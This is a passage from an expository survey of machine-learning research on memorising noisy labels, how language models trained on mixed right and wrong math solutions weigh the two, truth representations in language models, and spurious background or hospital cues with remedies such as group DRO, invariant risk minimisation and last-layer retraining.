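$$\lambda + \mu_\star^2 = \mu_1^2\left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right).$$

Both terms on the left keep the random labels from distorting the estimate of the rule. Regularisation does this by making the model fit all its training labels less closely, including the facts, whereas the private part absorbs the random labels and stores them. If μ⋆² alone equals the right-hand side, the model needs no regularisation and succeeds at both tasks. If μ⋆² is smaller, regularisation improves the estimate of the rule but loses facts. If it is larger, the model recalls every fact but learns the rule less well than it could.

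The table gives the error rates that follow from the paper's equations when 10% of the labels are random and there are about 2.2 training examples for every number in an input. Erf and ReLU are common functions used in networks, and each corresponds to a kernel.

| Kernel | μ⋆² / μ₁² | Rule errors, best λ | Facts forgotten, best λ | Rule errors, λ near 0 | Facts forgotten, λ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
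| Linear | 0 | 20.8% | 24% | 22.9% | 20% |
| Erf | 0.09 | 20.8% | 17% | 22.1% | 0% |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 20.8% | 1% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Matched to the formula | 0.94 | 20.8% | 0% | 20.8% | 0% |

A developer who tuned λ on new inputs alone would see the same 20.8% error rate in all four cases and not notice that the linear model got a quarter of the facts wrong. The best possible method for learning the rule from these data has an error rate of 20.1%. With the hinge loss, another common choice, no kernel reaches its best result on both tasks at once, although some come close.

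With λ near 0, every kernel in the table except the linear one shows benign overfitting, in which a model fits every training label, noise included, and still predicts well on new data. Earlier work mostly treated the stored noise as a harmless by-product, but here storing it is half of the task. Benign overfitting can still have drawbacks, as the erf row shows. With squared error and any choice of kernel, four times as much data only halves the rule errors in the long run, while the best possible method would cut them to a quarter. Regularisation doesn't change this rate, so storing the facts isn't what makes it slow. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can reach the faster rate and keep the facts.

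### Cats, dogs and automobiles

The theory fixes the kernel in advance, whereas a neural network learns its own measure of similarity. To see what difference this makes, Farné and colleagues built a training set of 6,144 photographs from CIFAR-10. Cats had the label +1, dogs had −1, and 1,228 automobiles had labels decided by coin toss. They trained networks without regularisation, froze everything except the last layer, and refitted that layer at many strengths of regularisation.

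The familiar conflict appeared in a two-layer network whose frozen layers still had their random starting weights. At the setting that best distinguished new cats from dogs, the network failed to return a substantial share of the automobile labels correctly. Training the two-layer network improved both results but did not remove the conflict. A trained four-layer network of about the same size returned all 1,228 automobile labels correctly at its best setting for cats and dogs. The two networks differed in more than depth, so the experiment can't show that depth made the difference. The theory also does not explain how training produced a representation that allows both.

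The photographs also make the task easier than it is in the theory, where facts and rule-following examples come from the same source and look alike. Here every fact is an automobile and every example of the rule is a cat or a dog, so a network can tell them apart by what is in the picture and memorize the automobiles' random labels without affecting how it classifies the animals. To match the theory, the experiment would have to give random labels to some of the cats and dogs.

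## Text that gives both right and wrong solutions

The wrong sums in the corrupted addition tables were random numbers, so no rule could produce them, but many human mistakes follow a rule. For example, a pupil who thinks 3(2x + 5) equals 6x + 5 will get every bracket wrong in the same way. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compares the two kinds of mistake by training small language models on mathematics problems that appear once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its latest version withdraws several claims made in the first.

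The main experiments used transformers with 3.5 to 86 million weights and 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the right answer is 2x + 15. A random error is a slip in one step, which might give 2x + 11. Coherent errors follow one false rule for each type of problem, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5. Each network was trained on right solutions mixed with only one of the two kinds of error. Right and wrong solutions were equally common and had the same format, so neither frequency nor style favoured the right ones.

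### The compression argument

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. Standard coding methods store a word in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the model gave it, so the total training loss is the length of the compressed text. The minimum description length principle recommends the model that minimises

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M),$$

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data with the model's help.

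As in the addition tables, a rule stays short however many problems it solves, while a list of random errors grows with each problem. A false rule can be as short as the true one. Krestnikov therefore predicted that networks would prefer right answers to random errors, but not to coherent errors that follow a single false rule. The preference should return if the wrong solutions came from several false rules, with one chosen at random for each problem. Each rule would be short, but recording which of N rules was used takes log₂ N bits per problem. For 5,000 problems, that is 5,000 bits with two rules and about 16,600 with ten.

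The argument describes an ideal learner and does not apply directly to gradient descent. Half of the text consists of wrong solutions, so the network's loss is lowest when it gives the right answer a probability of exactly 50%, however complicated the errors are. A preference for the right answer can come only from the network's limits or from how training proceeds. The loss does little to prevent such a preference, since giving the right answer 59% instead of 50% raises the loss by only 0.024 bits per problem.

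### Why one comparison misleads

The first version of the paper compared the probability of each right solution with that of one wrong solution and counted how often the right one was more probable. It was more probable in 85% of the comparisons with random errors in the largest network, and in about half of those with coherent errors. These results seemed to confirm the argument.

However, a network that only copies frequencies would give a similar result. Suppose a problem has five possible random errors and the network cannot predict which one will appear. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.1, so the right answer scores higher in every comparison, even though the wrong answers together are just as likely. If the errors follow a coherent rule, there is only one wrong answer, which gets the full 0.5, and the comparison is a tie.

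The corrected share, which Krestnikov calls the aggregate share, counts every wrong answer that the errors could have produced:

$$\text{corrected share} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{right}) + \sum_j P(\text{wrong}_j)}.$$

For the network that copies frequencies, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 5 × 0.1), or 50%, the neutral value. The table shows both measures. The last two columns come from a second collection of text, in which each problem appears with only one solution, either right or wrong.

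| Weights | Comparisons won against one random error | Corrected share, random errors | Corrected share, random errors, second collection | Corrected share, coherent errors, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

The network with 86 million weights prefers the right answer to random errors, but by only nine percentage points. In the first collection, the smaller networks show no preference for the right answer, so Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the effect exists at every size. Their low shares don't show a preference for errors either, because a network that cannot do the mathematics spreads its probability over many answers, most of them wrong. In a related set of problems with no wrong solutions in the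 training text, the corrected share should have been 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million weights but only 64.1% at 3.5 million, so the measure could miss a real preference in the smallest networks.

The right answer's share against coherent errors in the first collection was between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on network size. Krestnikov first took such values as a sign that networks might favour the simpler false rule, but later withdrew this claim as well. The false solutions were about 0.6 characters shorter on average, and a shorter solution tends to get a higher probability because the network has fewer characters to predict. When the two solutions had equal length, the right answer's share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

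The difference between the two kinds of error was larger when the networks wrote their own solutions. At 86 million weights, networks trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and those trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%. At 12 million weights the figures were 46.7% and 31.7%, although the corrected share showed no preference at that size. The networks wrote the most probable next character at each step, which favours an answer with a probability of 0.5 over five answers with 0.1 each. As with the mislabelled digits, scattered errors can therefore do little damage to a model's output even if the model assigns them half of its probability.

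Right answers also kept an advantage when random errors outnumbered them. With four errors for every right solution, the neutral value is 20%, but the right answer's share in the network with 86 million weights was 36.1%, or 31.4% among solutions of similar length. With coherent errors, each problem has only one wrong answer, so the comparisons are fair, and the networks usually preferred the more common answer. The smallest network preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of comparisons when 80% of the solutions did.

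### Failed tests of the compression argument

In the smallest network, the predicted rise with more false rules did not occur after correction. The right answer won 47% of comparisons with one false rule, 78% with two and 88% with ten, which initially seemed to be the strongest support for the argument. But adding rules also divides the probability of the wrong answers into smaller parts. The share corrected for this was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. The fall could be due to the network's weak mathematics, since the corrected share is unreliable at that size.

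A second experiment tested the same idea in larger networks. The false rule used a stored table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants, so it took longer to describe as the table grew. At 86 million weights, where the measure is reliable, the right answer's share of the probability rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when compared with only the wrong answer used in the text. But the corrected share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%, so Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the preference for right answers grows as the errors take longer to describe.

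The paper also measured compression directly with gzip, a common file-compression program. Across nine sets of text, the right answer tended to win more comparisons where the wrong solutions compressed less well, with a rank correlation of 0.67. Adding false rules makes the text more varied and splits the wrong answers, so it raises both the compressed size and the right answer's share of wins even if the model has no preference for the right answer. When Krestnikov used the corrected share for the five sets with one to ten rules, the correlation became −0.90, although five points are too few to establish a negative relation.

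The rule with a single constant is an exception to the finding that networks do not filter out coherent errors. It produces one wrong answer per problem, so the share should have been close to 50%. Instead, it was 55.6% at 86 million weights and about 63% in the two smallest networks. The right and wrong solutions were almost equal in length, and weak mathematics can only lower the share. So networks sometimes favour the right answer over a consistent error, but Krestnikov does not establish which properties of a false rule determine when this happens.

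### Errors that a network can predict

Krestnikov then tested whether it matters that a network can predict which wrong answer will appear. In these texts, each wrong solution had a product that was off by one of ten fixed amounts. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the amount, so a network could learn which amount went with each digit. Harder versions used the sum of two or three last digits. In comparison texts, the wrong answer came from a larger set of about 17 and was chosen either at random or by a calculation on all the numbers. No network learned this calculation. The table gives corrected shares on new problems, counting all the wrong answers in the larger set except in the row for a single false rule.

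| How the text picks the wrong answer | 474 million weights | 3.08 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By a calculation on all the numbers | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| By the sum of three last digits | 48.8% | not tested |
| By the sum of two last digits | 49.2% | not tested |
| By one last digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| By a single false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |

Random errors, a single false rule and the one-digit choice differed in the same way at all five model sizes, from 418 million to 3.08 billion weights. Krestnikov concludes that the share depends on predictability, not on description length. The test can't fully separate the two, because a choice that follows from one digit is both more predictable and shorter to describe than a random one.

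At 474 million weights, the right answer still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the text would have used, so a share of 43.4% also doesn't mean that the network had adopted the false answers. The low share could come from less confidence in the right answer. The networks trained on predictable errors and those trained on random errors also had not seen the same problems.

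The result for three last digits is hard to explain by predictability alone. If a network cannot predict which of ten offsets an error will use, the right answer should get 10/11, or 90.9%, of the combined probability of the right answer and any one offset. The measured figure was 91.6%, so the network could not predict these errors either, yet the corrected share stayed just below 50%. The random errors came from a larger set, so the variety of wrong answers may also matter.

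The design of the network may also matter. These networks use the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. A network with the older GPT-2 design and 413 million weights scored only 51.2% for the right answer against random errors on new problems, barely above neutral.

### Changed names in Wikipedia

To test ordinary text, Krestnikov used 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and versions of them with changed names, dates and numbers. Some versions replaced each item at random with another of the same type. Others used one fixed list of replacements, so that "France", for example, always became "Japan". With the fixed list, networks of up to 86 million weights gave the original paragraph a higher probability in 45.9% to 48.7% of comparisons. A consistent set of false names was therefore about as probable as the true one, although few of the paragraph pairs had equal lengths.

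With random replacements, the original won about 70% of comparisons. This isn't evidence of a preference for true text. A typical paragraph had eight replaced items, each with many possible substitutes, so the original would have won nearly every comparison even if the network only copied frequencies. The corrected share doesn't solve the problem, because even when only one item was changed, there were about 2,800 possible false versions, and a network trained only on the originals gave the true version 5.6% of the probability instead of nearly all of it.

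### Truth as a clue to the next statement

In most of Krestnikov's texts, whether one solution was right gave no information about whether the next one was. On the internet, though, a page that makes one false claim may be more likely to make another. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that this pattern can lead a model to represent truth. Earlier researchers had found that language models' internal vectors for true and false statements often lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, and that the same boundary separates them across different subjects.

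The evidence that false statements cluster comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled about 2.1% of events "certainly false". If these events were spread evenly, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%. This is only indirect support, because the labels record whether an event happened, not whether the article is accurate. If an article correctly reports that two companies did not sign a deal, the deal counts as a false event.

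Ravfogel and colleagues built a small artificial world to study the idea. Each training example has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that has memorised the correct attributes can check the first statement and use the result to predict the second. When there are many possible attributes, this reduces the loss on the second attribute by

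$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits on average. The gain is largest when half of the examples are true, where it is one bit. When 99% are true, it is only 0.08 bits.

In the simplest version, a network with one attention layer checks the first statement by adding up vectors to see whether they cancel. "France" adds a vector for the expected answer, "Paris", and subtracts one for "France". "Paris" adds a vector for "France" and subtracts one for "Paris". If all four contributions have a strength of 1, they sum to zero. For "France, Rome", the network adds "Paris" and "Italy" and subtracts "France" and "Rome", so nothing cancels and the total has a squared length of 4.

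The network then applies layer normalisation, which rescales the whole vector to a fixed length. After a true statement, the rest of the vector takes up less of this length, so the part that predicts Churchill's nationality becomes larger and the prediction more confident. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without this rescaling, no flat boundary can separate true from false statements in the simplified network at the first attribute.

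When the researchers trained all the weights of such a network, with 512 subjects and 99% true examples, learning had two phases. The network memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches of examples, and at that stage it predicted the correct second attribute even after a false first statement. After about 7,500 batches, a boundary between true and false appeared abruptly, and the network became less confident in the memorised attribute after a false statement. The same order appeared in small transformers trained on English sentences about facts. With no false examples, the boundary did not appear in the fully trained network, and further analysis suggests that such a network learns to ignore the first statement.

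In this world, the "true" attribute is just the one that most often follows its subject. If nearly all the training text gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the same mechanism would mark "Canberra" as false.

### Evidence from pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Meta's language model Llama 3 8B on sentences about which languages people speak. Placing two false sentences before the test sentence made the correct answer about 4.5 times less probable than placing two true ones. A classifier could separate true from false sentences with more than 95% accuracy using vectors from the model's middle and late layers. Adding the difference between the average vectors for true and false sentences to the model's vectors tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences. This suggests that the model uses this difference in its predictions.

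Evidence for the two phases is weaker in large models. Ravfogel and colleagues examined saved copies of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. Between training steps 1,000 and 10,000, the share of test facts that the model completed correctly rose from about 1% to 55%, while the score of a classifier that judged whether the preceding statements were true rose from 0.47, roughly the level of guessing, to 0.67. By step 143,000, they had reached 88% and 0.83. The two abilities largely developed together, perhaps because new facts kept appearing in the training data. The boundary also formed gradually over many layers, which suggests that layer normalisation did not create it in this model.

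### When the false statements agree

In both studies, consistency can help a model filter random errors. A random false attribute conflicts with the one the network has memorised, and a random slip in algebra is one of several wrong answers that divide the remaining probability. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test false attributes that belong to a consistent alternative account. Krestnikov tested consistent errors, and in most conditions the networks gave them about as much probability as the right answers.

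Suppose half of the pages on some subject give the true account, half give one false account, and no page mixes them. A model that identifies which account a page follows can better predict the rest of that page. Its internal vectors might separate the two sets of pages perfectly, but if the accounts are equally easy to learn, nothing in this training shows which is true. To find out, someone would need to check a claim against evidence from outside the pages, for example by doing the calculation.

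## Misleading backgrounds in bird photographs and chest X-rays

Krestnikov's texts were consistent with two answers and didn't show which was right. Photographs can pose a similar problem when an object and its background both predict the label. The background is then a misleading cue, like the umbrellas in the wet city, and testing on held-out photographs from the same collection doesn't reveal it.

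### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a data set called Waterbirds to study this problem. They cut birds out of photographs that came with exact outlines and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The water backgrounds were oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds were bamboo and broadleaf forests. The network has to decide whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list the sizes of the four groups, which add up to 4,795 images:

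| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A program that used only the background would get 95% of these images right and all 240 mismatched ones wrong. Average accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a network has learned to recognise birds. Sagawa and colleagues also report worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. To measure it reliably, they made a test set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. They then calculated average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training data.

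After further training, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. It had probably memorised many of the mismatched training images, since it did much worse on new ones.

Regularisation made this worse. With very strong weight decay, average accuracy was still 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%. When the researchers stopped training after one epoch, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Weight decay and early stopping suppress exceptions to widely shared patterns, which helps when the exceptions are wrong labels. Here the shared pattern was the background, and the exceptions were the correctly labelled images that contradicted it. Gradient coherence also favours the background, because 4,555 images support it.

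### Which hospital took the X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a misleading cue that had arisen by accident, unlike the one Sagawa and colleagues planted. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana for testing. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 1.0% of the Indiana X-rays.

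The study scored the networks by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, regardless of what the images showed, gave an AUC of 0.861, because Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections and NIH supplied 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia.

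A network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on the X-rays from Indiana. It also scored much lower when tested on each source separately, with 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. Networks trained only on Mount Sinai or only on NIH had scored 0.802 and 0.750 on X-rays from their own source, so combining the data hardly helped to identify sick patients in either place, and most of the apparent gain came from comparing patients across hospitals.

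A separate network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

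These results show that the pneumonia network could have used the hospital as a cue. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. In each set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but they varied how the cases were divided between the two sources.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC at the same two sources | AUC in Indiana |
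|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on new patients from the same sources, but this advantage did not carry over to Indiana. When both sources had the same share of pneumonia cases, the hospital did not help predict the diagnosis, and the network scored almost the same on new patients from those sources as on patients from Indiana.

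The Indiana collection contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise. The lowest score, 0.641, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.552 to 0.730, which overlaps the balanced set's interval of 0.645 to 0.819. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the misleading cue inflates scores at the original hospitals than that it damages performance elsewhere. In the main experiment, the network trained on both collections did better in Indiana than the networks trained on only one, which scored 0.725 and 0.756, although these intervals also overlap.

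Testing at another hospital can also miss a misleading cue that is present everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the tube, so a network might learn to detect tubes. It would score well at any hospital that treats patients this way, but would fail in an emergency department, where patients with a collapsed lung don't have a tube yet.

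### Two cues that counts cannot separate

In Waterbirds, the label always matches the bird but matches the background only 95% of the time. With enough images, a network could in principle learn that the bird is the better predictor. The problem is harder if the two cues are equally reliable. Suppose someone collects 800 photographs, half of them labelled "waterbird", in which the bird's shape and the background each match the label 95% of the time.

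| Shape of the bird | Background | Labelled "waterbird" | Labelled "landbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | Water | 361 | 1 |
| Waterbird | Land | 19 | 19 |
| Landbird | Water | 19 | 19 |
| Landbird | Land | 1 | 361 |

This table could have arisen in at least two ways, both with the same expected counts. In one, an annotator labelled the birds by shape with a 5% error rate, and the background matched the label in 95% of cases because of where people take photographs. In the other, the annotator labelled the scenery with the same error rate, and the bird matched the label in 95% of cases because of where birds live.

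Any calculation from the table therefore gives the same answer for both histories, and that answer is wrong for one of them. Collecting ten times as many photographs in the same way multiplies every count by about ten but does not resolve the ambiguity. The coincidental pairs in the shuffled corpus, by contrast, mostly disappeared in new data.

Unlike the peanuts and chilli, which always appear together, shape and background disagree in 76 photographs, but the label matches the shape in 38 of them and the background in the other 38. The network therefore reaches the lowest possible loss by giving both cues equal weight and predicting 50% whenever they disagree. If the shape is the real cue and the network is used where background and label are unrelated, its accuracy falls to 72.5%, while a network that used only the shape would still score 95%.

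In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result about data pooled from several environments, such as different places or times, with no record of which environment each example came from. They call a feature invariant if it directly causes the label, because its relation to the label then stays the same when other things change. They show that, for a given pool, a different set of invariant features that includes some of the misleading ones could have generated exactly the same data, so no method can tell from the inputs and labels alone which set is correct.

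Their own example uses two cues, one that agrees with the label 75% of the time and another that agrees 85% of the time. Either could be the invariant one, so the more reliable cue is not necessarily the real one.

Lin and colleagues turned this example into two sets of coloured handwritten digits. In one, shape determined the label, apart from random errors, and colour was misleading. In the other, colour determined the label and shape was misleading. Both sets had the same proportions of shapes, colours and labels in their pooled training data. In the test images, the misleading cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

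| Method | Knows the environments? | Test accuracy, colour misleading | Test accuracy, shape misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference (EIIL) | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the real cue alone | Not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Learning from failure gives extra weight to examples that a first model gets wrong. EIIL uses a first model's predictions to guess which environment each example came from, assuming that the model relies mainly on the misleading cue. That assumption was correct when the colour was misleading, but when the colour was the real cue, EIIL discarded the colour and did much worse than ordinary training. Invariant risk minimisation did well on both sets because it was given each example's environment.

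Under the theorem, learning from pooled data may still be possible if the developer correctly assumes which kind of cue is misleading, but that assumption has to come from somewhere other than the data. Lin and colleagues also propose a compromise for cases where nobody recorded the environments. They use additional information, such as the time or location of each example, to divide the data into groups across which the misleading cue is unstable. They derive conditions that this information must meet for the method to work.

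### Group labels

Sagawa and colleagues added information by recording the group of every training image, meaning the combination of bird and background. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), tries to minimise the loss in the worst group instead of the average loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i(\theta),$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, g for a group, n with the subscript g for the number of images in it, and ℓ for the loss on one image. In practice, the program keeps a multiplier for each group. It raises the multiplier when the group's loss is high, and scales the gradient of each image by its group's multiplier.

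The method needs regularisation to work well. A large network can fit every training image, which brings the loss in all four groups close to zero, so the multipliers have little effect. On Waterbirds, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% without extra regularisation and 84.6% with strong weight decay. Ordinary training with the same weight decay fell to 21.3%. Weight decay prevents the network from fitting every image, and the multipliers then determine which images it fails to fit.

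Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy, so Sagawa and colleagues added a penalty of C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. For the 56 waterbirds on land, this penalty is about eight times as large as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding the penalty raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

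The researchers also compared group DRO with a simpler method that uses the same labels to draw training examples equally often from each group. They tested both methods on Waterbirds and two other datasets. In one, models had to recognise blond hair in portraits of celebrities, and few of the blond people were men. In the other, models had to recognise contradictions between pairs of sentences, and words such as "never" were a misleading cue. The table shows worst-group accuracy after tuning each method.

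| Data set | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Portraits | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling brought most of the improvement on both sets of images, which suggests that the group labels mattered more there than the choice of algorithm. Equal sampling didn't help with the sentences, where the network seems to have fit the rarest group at the expense of the others.

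Somebody has to suspect a cue before labelling the groups, but the labels need not be exact. In one test, Sagawa and colleagues labelled the portraits by lipstick instead of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. A cue nobody has thought of, such as the way a scanner compresses images, might not match any of the recorded attributes.

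### Several environments

Invariant risk minimisation requires the developer to know which environment each example came from, but not which cue is misleading. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues explain the method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) using photographs of cows. If 80% of the cows in one country stand on green pasture and 90% do in another, the link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but varies, while the link between a cow's shape and the label "cow" should stay the same. Researchers usually shuffle their data before training, which destroys the information about which environment each example came from.

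The same approach could distinguish the background from the shape in the table of 800 photographs if the photographs came from two countries. The background might agree with the label 91% of the time in one country and 99% in the other, while the shape agreed 95% of the time in both. The pooled counts would not change, but only the shape would have a stable relation to the label. Choosing the shape would still require assuming that the stable cue is the real one.

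The practical version of the method adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_{e}\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left\lVert\nabla_{w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right\rVert^2\right].$$

Φ is the model's output, Rᵉ is its average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying the output by w makes the model more or less confident. The penalty is zero only if no small change in confidence would reduce the loss in any environment.

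Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on coloured digits. The shape agreed with the label 75% of the time, and the colour agreed 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. For a model that uses only the colour, the correct odds are 4 to 1 in the first environment and 9 to 1 in the second, so no single level of confidence is right for both. For a model that uses only the shape, the correct odds are 3 to 1 in both, so it incurs no penalty.

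In the test environment, the colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. Invariant risk minimisation reached 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% in the test environment, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a model trained on grey digits.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that such success depends on strict conditions. They analyse a model in which the inputs combine stable features with features that vary between environments, and assume unlimited data from each environment. If the inputs are a linear mixture of the features, the method finds the right predictor only when there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses only the varying features can have a lower training loss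 than the right one. The coloured digits had two environments and one varying feature, but photographs of cows vary in many features, including grass, light, weather and fences.

For non-linear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor exists that nearly minimises the penalised loss and behaves almost perfectly on the training data, but has almost zero accuracy when the misleading links are reversed. A low penalty therefore does not guarantee that the model has learned the stable features, although the proof does not show that gradient descent would find such a predictor. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple example in which the method selects a truly stable predictor even though another generalises better.

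*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven collections of images from several environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on the original paper about invariant risk minimisation, trained 45,900 networks and found that ordinary training, with a modern network and varied versions of each image, matched the best results of the time. On a collection that includes photographs, cartoons and sketches, for example, it averaged 85.7% in environments that the network had not seen, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method. In most of the collections, however, the environments differ mainly in style, which has little to do with the correct label, so the comparison is less informative about misleading cues like the colour of the digits.

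Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also point out that a developer's choice of settings such as λ depends on assumptions about the test data. With the coloured digits, a developer who chose a model by its accuracy on held-out images from the training environments would pick the one that relies on colour, because it scores 87.4% there and the better model scores only 70.8%.

### A small balanced set

Kirichenko and colleagues first asked whether networks trained on Waterbirds recognise the bird at all. They trained networks on several versions of the data and tested each network with both the usual backgrounds and plain grey ones.

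| Training images in which the background matches the bird | Worst-group accuracy, usual backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks could recognise the birds almost equally well in all three cases. They had therefore learned the birds' features despite the misleading backgrounds, but gave the backgrounds too much weight in the final decision. These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which probably explains how the one in the last row could recognise birds without having seen a mismatched image.

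The remedy is to retrain only the network's last layer, which combines the features into a prediction, on a small set in which the four groups are equally common. The background is then useless as a cue, so the new layer gives it less weight. Kirichenko and colleagues report that this matched or outperformed the best methods of the time with much less computation. The balanced set supplies the same kind of information as group labels, but for far fewer images.

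Retraining the last layer works only if the useful features still reach it. In another experiment, the researchers placed a picture of a 0 or a 1 above a harder picture and made the digit a misleading cue. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks relied on it completely and got every image wrong in at least one group where the digit and the harder picture did not match. Retraining could still recover the harder cue when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but worked poorly for cars and trucks unless the training data had included some mismatched images. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard useful features before the last layer. They retrained a classifier on features from all the layers and report better worst-group accuracy on several standard data sets.

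Many methods described as not needing group labels also depend on a balanced set. Kirichenko and colleagues observe that researchers still choose these methods' settings using held-out data with many images from the small groups. The theorem of Lin and colleagues implies that the information missing without group labels must come from another source.

### Changing one cue

The most direct way to separate two cues is to intervene, changing one while keeping the other the same and seeing what happens to the label. For the 800 photographs, someone could paste a duck onto a forest and ask the annotator for a new label. The answer will be "waterbird" 95% of the time if the annotator labels birds, but only 5% of the time if the annotator labels scenery. Based on average accuracy alone, one such image favours the correct history by odds of 19 to 1, and two that agree favour it by 361 to 1.

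The 76 mismatched photographs in the table provide no such evidence, even though some also show a waterbird on land, because nobody chose their backgrounds independently of the label. Choosing the background independently, as an intervention does, breaks whatever process had linked it to the label.

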